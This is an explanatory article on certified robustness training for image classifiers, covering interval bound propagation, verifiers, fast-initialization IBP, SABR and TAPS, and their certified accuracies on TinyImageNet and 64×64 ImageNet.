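# Certified training results on TinyImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet

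## What a certified accuracy on these datasets measures

An image classifier uses the colour values of an image to compute a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs but badly on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the prediction changes. Certified training, a line of research that took shape around 2018, produces networks for which a program can prove, one image at a time, that no alteration below a fixed size changes the prediction.

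Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes. The largest datasets on which researchers regularly report results for the bound-based methods are TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, and the 1,000-class ImageNet collection reduced to 64×64 pixels. Certified accuracies on these two datasets are low by the standards of ordinary image recognition. The first for 64×64 ImageNet, in 2018, was 6.13%. The meaning of a certified accuracy depends as much on the exact property and the program that checks it as on the network.

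### The property, and three kinds of accuracy

Write x for an image, y for its true class and s(x, i) for the score that the network gives to class i. The network is robust at x, for a radius ε, if

s(x′, y) > s(x′, i) for every wrong class i and every x′ within ε of x.

"Within ε" means that no colour value of any pixel differs by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 1 here, so ε = 1/255 is one step in an 8-bit image. The largest change to any single value is the ℓ∞ distance. The main alternative, ℓ2, is the Euclidean length of the whole change. It has its own methods, some of which give guarantees that hold only with high probability.

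The property requires the network's answer to be correct as well as stable, so an image that the network already gets wrong can never count. Nobody can check the property by trying every case. A 64×64 colour image holds 12,288 values, and if each can go up one step, down one step or stay the same, the number of variants has more than 5,800 digits, even without counting the fractional values in between.

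Papers in this field report up to three percentages for a network. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs, proves the property above.

On the same network and images, accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, because a proof rules out every attack. Clean accuracy is at least as high as either, because the unaltered image is itself one of the permitted x′. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports all three for TinyImageNet networks that he trained with CC-IBP, a method that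 mixes attacks with guaranteed bounds. Averaged over six training runs at ε = 1/255, clean accuracy was 41.31%, accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard battery of attacks) was 30.00%, and certified accuracy was 26.45%. The last two differ by 3.55 percentage points, which is the share of images on which AutoAttack found no harmful change and the verifier found no proof. The share of images on which these networks are truly robust therefore lies somewhere between 26.45% and 30.00%.

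Certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack if the two are measured on different images. Elsewhere in the same paper, a TinyImageNet network has 32.6% certified accuracy and 32.30% accuracy under attack, which is possible because the certified figure covers only the first 500 images.

### What an attack can and cannot establish

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the image and computes how a small change in each colour value would affect the network's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. It then moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit, and repeats. If the answer changes along the way, the network is not robust at that image. A failed attack is very weak evidence of robustness, because the search can stop at a local maximum of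 the loss and miss a change to the image that would alter the answer.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this. The small network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starting points, with ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a two.

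At every step, adversarial training alters the training images with PGD or a similar attack and fits the network to the altered images. The resulting networks hold up well under attack, but verifiers can prove little about their robustness. On 64×64 ImageNet, a network De Palma trained this way kept 25.34% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255, but a strong verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified none of the first 500 images. On TinyImageNet, the same training method gave 34.17% accuracy under attack and 17.4% certified accuracy on the first 500 images.

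A missing proof of robustness does not show that such networks are fragile, since the verifier may just as easily be too weak to find one, as happens with the simplest verifier.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit on the value each neuron can take while the image varies within ε. It starts from the pixels, where the limits are the colour value minus and plus ε, and works forward one layer at a time.

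A linear layer (convolutions count as linear) multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b. Describe the inputs by their centres μ and half-widths r, so that each lies between μ − r and μ + r. The outputs then have

- new centre: Wμ + b
- new half-width: |W|r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The absolute values are there because the worst case for one output pushes each input to whichever end of its interval hurts most: up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative. The activation function in these networks is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. It never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to both limits. Gowal and colleagues put the cost of the whole computation at about two ordinary passes through the network.

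For any single neuron in the first layer these limits are exact. The trouble starts when two neurons meet again further on, because IBP has forgotten that they depend on the same pixels. Take a network with one input x, which may vary between −0.1 and 0.1, and two class scores:

a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x + 0.9).

Suppose that the true class is the one with score a. Neither ReLU clips its input over this range, so the margin a − b is exactly 0.1 for every x in it, and the network is robust. IBP bounds a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.8 and 1.0. Its lower bound on the margin combines the lowest a with the highest b, although no single x produces both. In the formulas above, the centre is 0.1 and the half-width is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives an interval from −0.1 to 0.3. This interval contains the true margin but also negative numbers, so IBP cannot prove that the network is robust.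 The property holds here for every ε below 1, but IBP can prove it only for ε below 0.05.

Gowal and colleagues recover some of the lost information with little extra computation by folding the subtraction of two scores into the last linear layer and bounding the margin directly. If the scores were h + 1 and h, with h between 0 and 2, bounding them separately would put the margin between −1 and 3, while subtracting first gives 1. This method cannot help with a and b above, because two ReLUs separate them from the input.

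### Cheap verifiers and complete ones

CROWN takes more computation than IBP but keeps more information. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and passes limits forward as linear functions of the input instead of as numbers. In the example, it keeps a = x + 1 and b = x + 0.9, so the x cancels in a − b and the margin is 0.1.

Straight-line bounds can also be too loose. Let the scores be a = ReLU(x) + 0.1 and b = ReLU(x), from two separate neurons, with x between −0.3 and 0.3. The margin is again always 0.1, but now both ReLUs bend inside the range. The tightest straight line above b's ReLU is x/2 + 0.15, and the most helpful line below a's ReLU is x/2. These give a lower limit of 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 on the margin, so CROWN cannot decide this case. Splitting the range at zero settles it. Both ReLUs give 0 on the left and x on the right, so the margin is exactly 0.1 in each half.

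Branch and bound applies this step repeatedly to real networks. When a quick bound leaves an image undecided, the program picks a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive, treats the two possibilities as separate problems, and computes bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. Such a verifier is complete, which means that it always reaches a verdict given unlimited time. IBP and CROWN are incomplete because they prove an image robust only if their lower bound on every margin is positive, and otherwise leave it undecided.

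Solving the exact problem can take too long, because it is NP-hard and in the worst case n undecided ReLUs lead to 2ⁿ pieces. CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network used in most of these experiments, has about 230,000 ReLUs on a CIFAR-10 image and, by the same count, about 820,000 on a 64×64 one. At a small radius most of them never need splitting, but the number that might need it grows with the size of the image.

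How much the choice of verifier matters can be seen by holding the network fixed. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, checked the same CC-IBP networks in three ways, with these certified accuracies:

| Dataset and radius | IBP alone | Better of CROWN and IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
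| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
| 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.92% | 10.64% | 11.87% |

On TinyImageNet, the same network's certified accuracy ranges from almost zero to 26.39%, depending on the verifier. The second row looks different because that network was trained much more heavily on interval bounds, so IBP can verify it. Interval bounds had a weight of one half in its training objective, compared with one hundredth for the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 and the TinyImageNet network, and one twentieth for the 64×64 ImageNet network.

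Every program of this kind needs a time limit, and an image still undecided when time runs out counts as not certified. Gowal and colleagues, who used a general-purpose optimiser with ten minutes per image and then a cheaper fallback, call such images attackable. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. The error can be negligible. For a small network on the 10,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST test set, Gowal and colleagues had 3, 18 and 58 timeouts at three increasing radii, so certified accuracy was too low by at most 0.03, 0.18 and 0.58 percentage points. The possible error is sometimes larger. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports timeout rates of 5.70% at ε = 2/255 and 12.55% at 8/255 in an evaluation of branch and bound.

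The time allowed for verification also varies between papers. De Palma and colleagues allowed up to 1,800 seconds per image and stopped early when success looked unlikely, while De Palma allowed 600 seconds three years later. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two papers could therefore come from the verifier alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes complete verification as a growing bottleneck for the whole field, because better training has little practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. The competition's benchmark for this bottleneck has 60 problems from six certified networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

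### From a bound to a training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which falls as the true class pulls ahead of the others. For robustness the natural target is the worst loss over all permitted x′. Computing it is as hard as exact verification, so methods work with stand-ins on either side:

loss at the image an attack found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from guaranteed bounds.

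Adversarial training lowers the left-hand quantity. The first successful certified training lowers the right-hand one. Gowal and colleagues build a set of pessimistic scores ŝ in which the true class sits at its lower limit and all the others at their upper limits, and they feed these to the cross-entropy ℓ as if the network had produced them. The full objective is

L = κ · ℓ(s, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ŝ, y),

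where s are the scores on the unaltered image. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target little by little. They found the gradual rise in ε to be necessary. Since every step in computing ŝ is simple arithmetic on the weights, the usual gradient methods apply.

The two stand-ins affect training differently in the toy network. Give x a weight w, so that a = ReLU(wx + 1) and b = ReLU(wx + 0.9). With w = 1, the margin is always 0.1 and the true worst-case loss is 0.644. Changing w a little doesn't change the attacked loss, so adversarial training leaves w at 1. IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.1 − 0.2w, which at w = 1 is −0.1 and gives a loss of 0.744. Shrinking w lowers that loss, and the IBP proof succeeds once w is below 0.5.

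Nothing is lost in this example because the answer never depended on x. In a real network, the weights that IBP shrinks also carry information about the image, so networks trained purely on such bounds have lower clean accuracy. In return, their robustness is easier to prove. On the network that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certifies 31.56% of the test images, and the exact solver certifies only slightly more, 32.04%.

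Many later methods train on a loss between the two stand-ins, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Researchers call such a loss unsound, but the term applies only to training. The verifier computes new bounds from the final weights after training, so its proofs are valid regardless of the training loss.

### The datasets and their floors

De Palma and colleagues list the sizes of the datasets as follows. The last column is simple arithmetic.

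| Dataset | Pixels | Classes | Training images | Evaluation images | Certified accuracy of a constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 64×64 ImageNet | 64×64 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 0.1% |

TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, fewer than CIFAR-10 (5,000) or 64×64 ImageNet (nearly 1,300). TinyImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet have the same image size, so they differ mainly in the number of classes and the amount of data.

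For both of the larger datasets, the evaluation images are the validation set. De Palma and colleagues tuned their training settings directly on these images, which they describe as seemingly standard practice in the area. This doesn't invalidate any individual proof, but the reported percentages are probably slightly higher than the methods would achieve on new images. The evaluation sets also vary in size. Gowal and colleagues report their 2018 result for 64×64 ImageNet on 10,000 validation images rather than 50,000.

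A constant classifier, which always predicts the same class, is provably robust at any radius because no perturbation can change its output. If classes are equally frequent, its certified accuracy is one divided by the number of classes. A result must exceed this floor to be evidence that a classifier recognises images. The floor is 0.1% on 64×64 ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10, so a certified accuracy of 6.13% on the former is about sixty times the floor, while 35% on the latter is three and a half times. This comparison favours datasets with many classes, and exceeding the floor isn't enough to make a classifier worth deploying.

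The floor is also why papers report clean accuracy next to certified accuracy. Certified accuracy alone can rank a constant classifier above a network that classifies most images correctly. De Palma adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 that classifies 88.23% of unaltered test images correctly, but his verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500. The constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, scores 10% on both measures.

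## Fast-initialization IBP: better TinyImageNet results in 80 epochs

Before 2021, the best certified networks took hundreds or thousands of epochs (passes through the training images) to train, partly because they needed a long warm-up, the phase of IBP training in which ε rises to its target. Shi and colleagues (2021) traced the long warm-up to intervals that are far too wide in a newly initialized network and to IBP training leaving most of the ReLUs permanently off. After fixing both problems, they trained a TinyImageNet network in 80 epochs to 25.71% clean accuracy and 17.64% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255. The previous best certified accuracy was 15.86%, from a network trained for 800 epochs.

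### Why the intervals explode

Suppose the intervals entering a linear layer have an average width of D. The layer multiplies widths by |W|, and its initial weights are random, so a neuron with n inputs has an average output width of n · E|W| · D, where E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight.

The ReLU that follows halves this average. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so every interval has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of zero. An interval from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3, while its mirror image, from −3 to 1, becomes 0 to 1. Both were 4 wide before the ReLU. Afterwards their widths are 3 and 1, an average of 2. Every such pair behaves in the same way because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for any number t. A linear layer and its ReLU together therefore multiply the average width by

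growth factor = (n/2) · E|W|.

CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the inner layers and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the output. Earlier CROWN-IBP training used Xavier initialization, a standard method that here draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron. The average absolute weight is then 1/(2√n), so the growth factor is √n/4, which exceeds 1 when a neuron has more than 16 inputs.

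In CNN-7 a neuron of the first layer has 27 inputs, three colours in a window of 3×3 pixels. Later convolutions have 576 or 1,152 inputs per neuron, and the first fully connected layer has 32,768. Shi and colleagues measured these growth factors, averaged over 100 random draws:

| Initialization | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
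| Orthogonal (Gowal and colleagues, 2018) | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming, uniform | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
| IBP initialization | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The growth factors multiply from layer to layer. CNN-7 has two layers with 576 inputs per neuron and two with 1,152, so under uniform Xavier initialization the intervals grow about 150,000-fold before the output layer. A pixel interval 2/255 wide would end up about 1,200 wide. A loss computed from bounds this wide depends almost entirely on the widths and very little on the image. A slow warm-up avoids the problem by starting with a tiny ε, so that training can shrink the weights before ε reaches its full value.

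### An initialization with a growth factor of one

The remedy follows directly from the formula. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then E|W| = σ√(2/π). Setting the growth factor to 1 gives

(n/2) · σ · √(2/π) = 1, so σ = √(2π)/n.

The standard deviation σ of the weights now shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. For n = 576 inputs, σ is about 0.0044, compared with about 0.024 for uniform Xavier weights. Residual networks add a layer's input back to its output, which contributes another factor of about two. Halving the weights after each such connection removes this factor.

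Small weights also shrink the ordinary signal. Each layer multiplies the variance of the neurons' values by π/n, so with n = 576 inputs their standard deviation drops roughly fourteenfold. Early in the warm-up, when ε is close to zero, certified training is nearly the same as ordinary training, which works less well when the signal shrinks this way. Shi and colleagues give this as a reason the new initialization alone did not improve certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

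Better evidence that growth at initialization matters comes from CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where they also trained plain IBP from Kaiming initialization, which has larger growth factors than Xavier. Certified accuracy was 31.93%, against 32.99% with Xavier. The difference is about one point, so poor initialization lowers final accuracy somewhat, but training can overcome most of its effect.

### ReLUs that are always off

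Over the permitted range of images, a ReLU is inactive if its input is never positive, active if its input is never negative, and unstable if its input can have either sign. An inactive ReLU outputs zero, so its interval has no width and does not loosen later bounds. Active and unstable ReLUs pass forward some or all of the width of their input intervals. The easiest way to lower a loss built on interval bounds is therefore to turn ReLUs off, but a network with most of its ReLUs off has little capacity to tell classes apart. Shorter warm-ups worsened this imbalance between inactive ReLUs and the rest.

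The main countermeasure is batch normalization, which subtracts each neuron's average over a batch of images from its value, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Shi and colleagues computed the average and standard deviation from unaltered images and applied the same operation to both limits of each interval. Centring the values near zero makes more of them positive, so more ReLUs are on. Earlier versions of CNN-7 had batch normalization only after the convolutions, and Shi and colleagues added it after the fully connected hidden layer.

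They tested the two halves of the operation separately, on CNN-7 trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All figures are percentages:

| Batch normalization | Active ReLUs | Inactive ReLUs | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37 | 90.57 | 42.64 | 30.09 |
| Subtract the average only | 13.48 | 84.73 | 44.64 | 31.93 |
| Divide by the standard deviation only | 16.94 | 80.40 | 45.59 | 32.22 |
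| Both | 21.30 | 75.90 | 48.28 | 34.42 |

Certified accuracy rises with the share of active ReLUs in every row, and full batch normalization adds 4.33 points. The last row is the complete method. Without batch normalization, it does worse than the plain IBP baseline (32.99%), so the other two fixes depend heavily on batch normalization.

But batch normalization partly undoes the new initialization. The initialization makes the neurons' values small, and batch normalization then divides by their small standard deviation, which widens the intervals again. On CNN-7 with full batch normalization, Shi and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the ratio of the average interval width at the last layer to that at the input. In the first epoch it was 16.29 with the usual initialization and 11.56 with theirs. By the fourth epoch the values were 11.90 and 11.24. If these are natural logarithms, the intervals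 still grew about 100,000-fold in the first epoch with the new initialization, but the usual one made them more than a hundred times wider than that. By the fourth epoch, the widths differed by less than a factor of two. The initialization therefore helps mainly in the first few epochs, which matters most when the warm-up is short.

### Two penalties during the warm-up

The formula for the growth factor relies on a symmetry assumption. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certified Training* that this assumption holds at initialization but fails in trained networks, where more ReLUs are inactive than active. In an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, they counted 26.2% active and 73.8% inactive ReLUs on individual images. For very narrow intervals, the ReLU then multiplies the average width by the share of active neurons, and the factor returns to one half only for very wide intervals.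 They also found that most linear and convolutional layers widen intervals by a factor between 10 and 100. Good initialization alone therefore doesn't keep the intervals narrow.

Shi and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss for this reason. One applies when a layer's intervals are, on average, more than twice as wide as those at the input. The other applies when a layer's inactive ReLUs heavily outweigh its active ones, or the reverse. The weight of both penalties falls to zero as ε approaches its target, so the final epochs train on the ordinary IBP loss.

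The starting weight of the penalties needs little tuning. On CIFAR-10, values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave certified accuracies between 33.09% and 34.58%, each averaged over five runs. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for all their main CIFAR-10 results and 0.1 for TinyImageNet, where the radius is smaller.

### Where the TinyImageNet gain comes from

The TinyImageNet experiments covered three architectures: CNN-7, a Wide-ResNet (a residual network with few but broad layers) and a ResNeXt (a residual network that splits its layers into parallel groups). CNN-7 gave the best results. Interval growth was more severe in the ResNeXt, where the new initialization lowered the certified error on the training images most clearly in the early epochs.

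Training is much faster. The published timings for CNN-7 cover 80 epochs: one of ordinary training, ten with rising ε and 69 at the full radius. With fast initialization, this takes about 9.8 hours on one graphics card of that period, compared with 9.5 for plain IBP and 10.2 for CROWN-IBP. At that rate, 800 epochs of plain IBP would take four days.

The 1.78-point gain in accuracy, from 15.86% to 17.64%, is harder to attribute because the two networks differ in more than the initialization and the penalties. The earlier work cropped the images to 56×56 pixels for training and testing. Shi and colleagues padded the cropped training images back to 64×64 and tested on whole images. They also removed an averaging layer from the Wide-ResNet because the layer worsened results with every training method they tried.

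A more informative comparison is with CNN-7 trained for the same 80 epochs using plain IBP or CROWN-IBP. The complete method's certified accuracy was less than one point higher than either. Plain IBP must therefore have certified more than 16.64% of the images, which beats the 800-epoch record. At least 0.78 points of the 1.78-point gain over that record came from parts of the set-up that plain IBP shared, not from the repairs specific to the complete method. Each TinyImageNet figure comes from a single training run. Repeated CIFAR-10 runs had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.5 points in certified accuracy, so part of the complete method's lead over plain IBP and CROWN-IBP could be chance.

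On CIFAR-10 the lead over plain IBP is similar in size but better supported. At 8/255 the complete method averaged 34.42% certified accuracy against 32.99% for plain IBP, and its best network reached 34.97%. It also led at 2/255 (52.85% against 51.25%) and at 16/255 (24.48% against 23.64%). Since it led at all three radii, the repairs probably do raise certified accuracy, by about one point.

They also tried the repairs on CROWN-IBP, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Batch normalization raised certified accuracy from 31.98% to 33.07%, and from 23.89% to 31.20% with loss fusion, a shortcut that makes the method practical when there are many classes. With batch normalization in place, the new initialization and the penalties made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues suggest that CROWN-IBP needs them less because its linear bounds are tight for active ReLUs as well as inactive ones, so its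 loss favors inactive ReLUs less. About 19% of the ReLUs were active in a CROWN-IBP network even without the penalties.

This suggests that batch normalization was the most valuable of the three changes. It is also the least specific to interval bounds, since it helps ordinary training too. The initialization and the penalties made a ten-epoch warm-up workable. Müller and colleagues similarly describe the contribution as equal accuracy with a much shorter training schedule.

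The improved IBP still has the limits of interval bounds, which matter most at small radii. CROWN-IBP normally switches to pure interval bounds by the end of the warm-up. A version that keeps its linear bounds throughout training reached 56.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 3.54 points more than the improved IBP. This version takes more computation to train. Loss fusion reduces the computation, but certified accuracy fell to 39.56% with it. TinyImageNet's even smaller radius favours the linear bounds, but its 200 classes make them take much more computation without loss fusion.

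### The origin of the 17.93% figure

Later papers often use slightly different numbers for comparison. In their table of TinyImageNet results, Müller and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues with 25.92% clean and 17.87% certified accuracy for IBP, and 25.62% and 17.93% for CROWN-IBP. Neither pair is in the main TinyImageNet table of Shi and colleagues' published paper or in its supplement, which reports accuracies for MNIST and CIFAR-10 only. Both pairs appear to come from a preprint of the same work. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, repeats them but attributes the CROWN-IBP figures to Xu and colleagues (2020).

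The discrepancy is harmless for most purposes, since 17.64%, 17.87% and 17.93% lie within 0.3 points of one another, but it changes the ranking of the two methods. In the published comparison the improved IBP beats CROWN-IBP on CNN-7, whereas in the later tables CROWN-IBP is ahead by 0.06 points, or six images out of 10,000. That difference is too small to show which method is better. Both baselines were also probably undertrained, since *CTBENCH* obtained 19.82% for IBP and 22.14% for CROWN-IBP when it reran them.

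## SABR and TAPS: training on part of the worst case

Even with the improvements by Shi and colleagues, IBP training produced networks with certified accuracy below 18% on TinyImageNet. Its loss covers every point inside the interval bounds, including many that no permitted image can produce. SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes interval bounds for only a small box inside the permitted region. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS (Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks), which bounds the whole region through the front part of the network and uses an adversarial attack for the rest. STAPS, which combines the two methods, reached 22.16% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255.

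### What bounding the whole region costs

IBP bounds the gap between a wrong class's score and the true class's score with an interval, described by its centre and half-width. The training loss depends on their sum, which is the worst value the bounds allow for the gap. Müller and colleagues call the centre the accuracy term and the half-width the robustness term. Training can lower the loss by reducing either term, but if the intervals are far too wide, much of the change in the weights goes into narrowing them.

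They measured this conflict on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by comparing the losses' gradients. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two losses push the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. The similarity between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss on unaltered images was 0.56 in an IBP-trained network. The similarity between the SABR loss and the ordinary loss was 0.81 in a SABR-trained network.

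In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out which weights make interval bounds exact. Their simplest case has two linear layers with no ReLU between them. An input affects an output through every hidden neuron, and each of these routes contributes the product of two weights. If two routes contribute +3 and −2, the true effect is 1, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 5. The bounds are exact only if all nonzero contributions from each input to each output have the same sign.

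This condition severely restricts what the network can compute. With d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, each of the d² input-output pairs has a positive or negative overall effect. Only 2d − 1 of these signs can be chosen freely (19 of 100 when d = 10), and they determine the rest.

The same work defines tightness as the true width of the output divided by the width IBP computes, so it is 1/5 in the example with two routes. For ReLU networks, tightness is measured using very small changes around each image. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, tightness was 0.803 after IBP training, 0.182 after SABR and 0.001 after adversarial training. Clean accuracy was higher where tightness was lower, at 63.0% for IBP, 75.6% for SABR and 81.2% for adversarial training.

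A network can be provably robust without tight interval bounds. COLT, a 2020 method that trains without interval bounds, has a tightness of only 0.009 on this architecture, but its published certified accuracy is 60.7%, compared with 51.3% for IBP training. The verifiers used for both accuracy figures were similarly precise and required similar amounts of compute.

### SABR: a small box around an attack

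SABR uses the same arithmetic as IBP but starts from a smaller box. For each training image x, it does the following:

1. Run a PGD attack of eight steps from a random starting point within ε of the image. The result is a point x* with a high loss.
2. Set the half-width of the box to τ = λε, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
3. Move x* towards the image just far enough for the box to fit inside the permitted region. In practice, this means clipping every colour value of x* to within ε − τ of its original value. The result is the centre c.
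4. Propagate the box from c − τ to c + τ through the network with IBP, and compute the cross-entropy from the resulting worst-case scores.

Colour values near 0 or 1 have less room to change, so the box is proportionally narrower there.

Take an "image" with a single colour value, x = 0.5, and let ε = 0.1, so that the value may vary between 0.4 and 0.6. Let the network have two scores, with a for the true class:

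a = ReLU(x + 0.5) and b = ReLU(2x − 0.2).

Neither ReLU clips its input in this range, so the margin a − b equals 0.7 − x. Its minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.6, so the network is robust. IBP combines the lowest a over the whole range (0.9) with the highest b (1.0) and gets a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin.

For SABR with λ = 0.4, the half-width τ is 0.04. The attack moves to x* = 0.6, where a box centred on x* would extend to 0.64. Clipping moves the centre to 0.56, and the box now runs from 0.52 to 0.60. The lowest a in this box is 1.02 and the highest b is 1.00, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.02. Other values of λ give:

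| λ | Box | Lower bound on the margin | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 only | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.654 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.683 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 to 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.713 |
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.744 |

SABR becomes adversarial training at λ = 0, where the box shrinks to the attack point, and IBP training at λ = 1, where the box fills the whole permitted region. Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.4 for TinyImageNet and 0.7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

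The bound changes in proportion to λ in this example because no ReLU clips. In a trained network, shrinking the box shrinks the output intervals by a larger factor, because most ReLUs have negative inputs. An input interval centred at −0.5 with a half-width of 0.4 lies entirely below zero, so the ReLU's output interval has zero width. Doubling the half-width to 0.8 raises the upper end to 0.3, which makes the output interval 0.3 wide. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width of a ReLU layer grows faster than the input width whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones. The effect compounds over the layers, and in their IBP-trained and SABR-trained networks the loss grew roughly exponentially with the size of the box.

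### Why an unsound loss can still lead to valid proofs

In the one-value example, the attack always finds the worst point because the margin falls steadily as x rises. In a deep network, however, PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss. If the attack in the example had stopped at 0.4, the box would run from 0.40 to 0.48, with a lower bound of 0.14 on the margin and a loss of 0.626, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.644. SABR's loss is unsound because it can be low for an image even when a harmful change exists outside the box.

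The validity of the proofs does not depend on this loss, because the verifier checks the whole region of radius ε after training. If the loss missed too many harmful changes, the verifier would certify fewer images, but those certificates would still be valid.

The position of the box has a large effect on how many images the verifier can certify. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with λ = 0.05 and different ways of choosing the centre, and verified the first 1,000 test images:

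| Centre of the box | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack point, moved inwards to fit (SABR) | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| PGD attack point, box may extend beyond the region | 80.0 | 61.9 |
| Point from a weaker, single-step attack | 80.8 | 58.2 |
| Unaltered image | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| Random point | 84.1 | 28.3 |

Without an attack to place the box, certified accuracy fell by more than half. With a weaker attack, it fell by only 2.8 points, so the attack does not need to find the exact worst case. Replacing the interval bounds in SABR with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds lowered certified accuracy to 56.7%, which Müller and colleagues attribute to a harder optimization problem.

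### TAPS: intervals in the front, attacks in the back

Even a small box produces wide intervals after enough layers. TAPS limits this growth by using interval bounds in only part of the network. It splits the network at a chosen layer into a front part and a back part, and then processes each image in these steps:

1. Propagate the whole permitted region through the front part with IBP. This gives a lower and an upper limit for every neuron at the split, and together these limits form a box.
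2. Search the box with PGD for neuron values that make the back part's output as bad as possible.
3. Compute the cross-entropy from the worst scores that the search found.

The box overestimates the worst-case loss because it includes combinations of neuron values that no permitted image produces. The attack can underestimate the loss if it misses the worst point in the box. Mao and colleagues designed TAPS so that these errors partly cancel. On a small network for which they could compute the exact worst-case loss, SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's.

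The earlier toy network, with scores ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x + 0.9), shows the error that the attack avoids. If this network were the back part, with a neuron at the split supplying x, IBP would still show only that the margin is at least −0.1. PGD would find the true margin of 0.1 because it evaluates both scores at the same point.

#### Passing gradients through the attack

Training the front part requires the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights. Those weights determine the bounds of the box, and the attack then picks a point ẑ inside it. But ẑ is the result of a search, so there is no useful formula for how it changes when the bounds move. COLT also attacked a middle layer inside computed bounds, but it could not send gradients back across the split, so it trained only the back part at any one time and moved the split through the network in stages. Training a four-layer network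 took almost two days.

TAPS uses an invented gradient, which Mao and colleagues call the gradient connector. For one neuron with lower limit l and upper limit u, the share of the gradient that reaches the lower limit is

max(0, 1 − (ẑ − l) / (c(u − l))), with c = 0.5.

The upper limit's share is symmetric. If ẑ lies on the lower limit, that limit receives the full gradient, and if ẑ is halfway between the limits, neither receives any. With l = 0.2, u = 1.0 and ẑ = 0.4, ẑ is a quarter of the way from l to u, so the lower limit receives half the gradient and the upper limit receives none.

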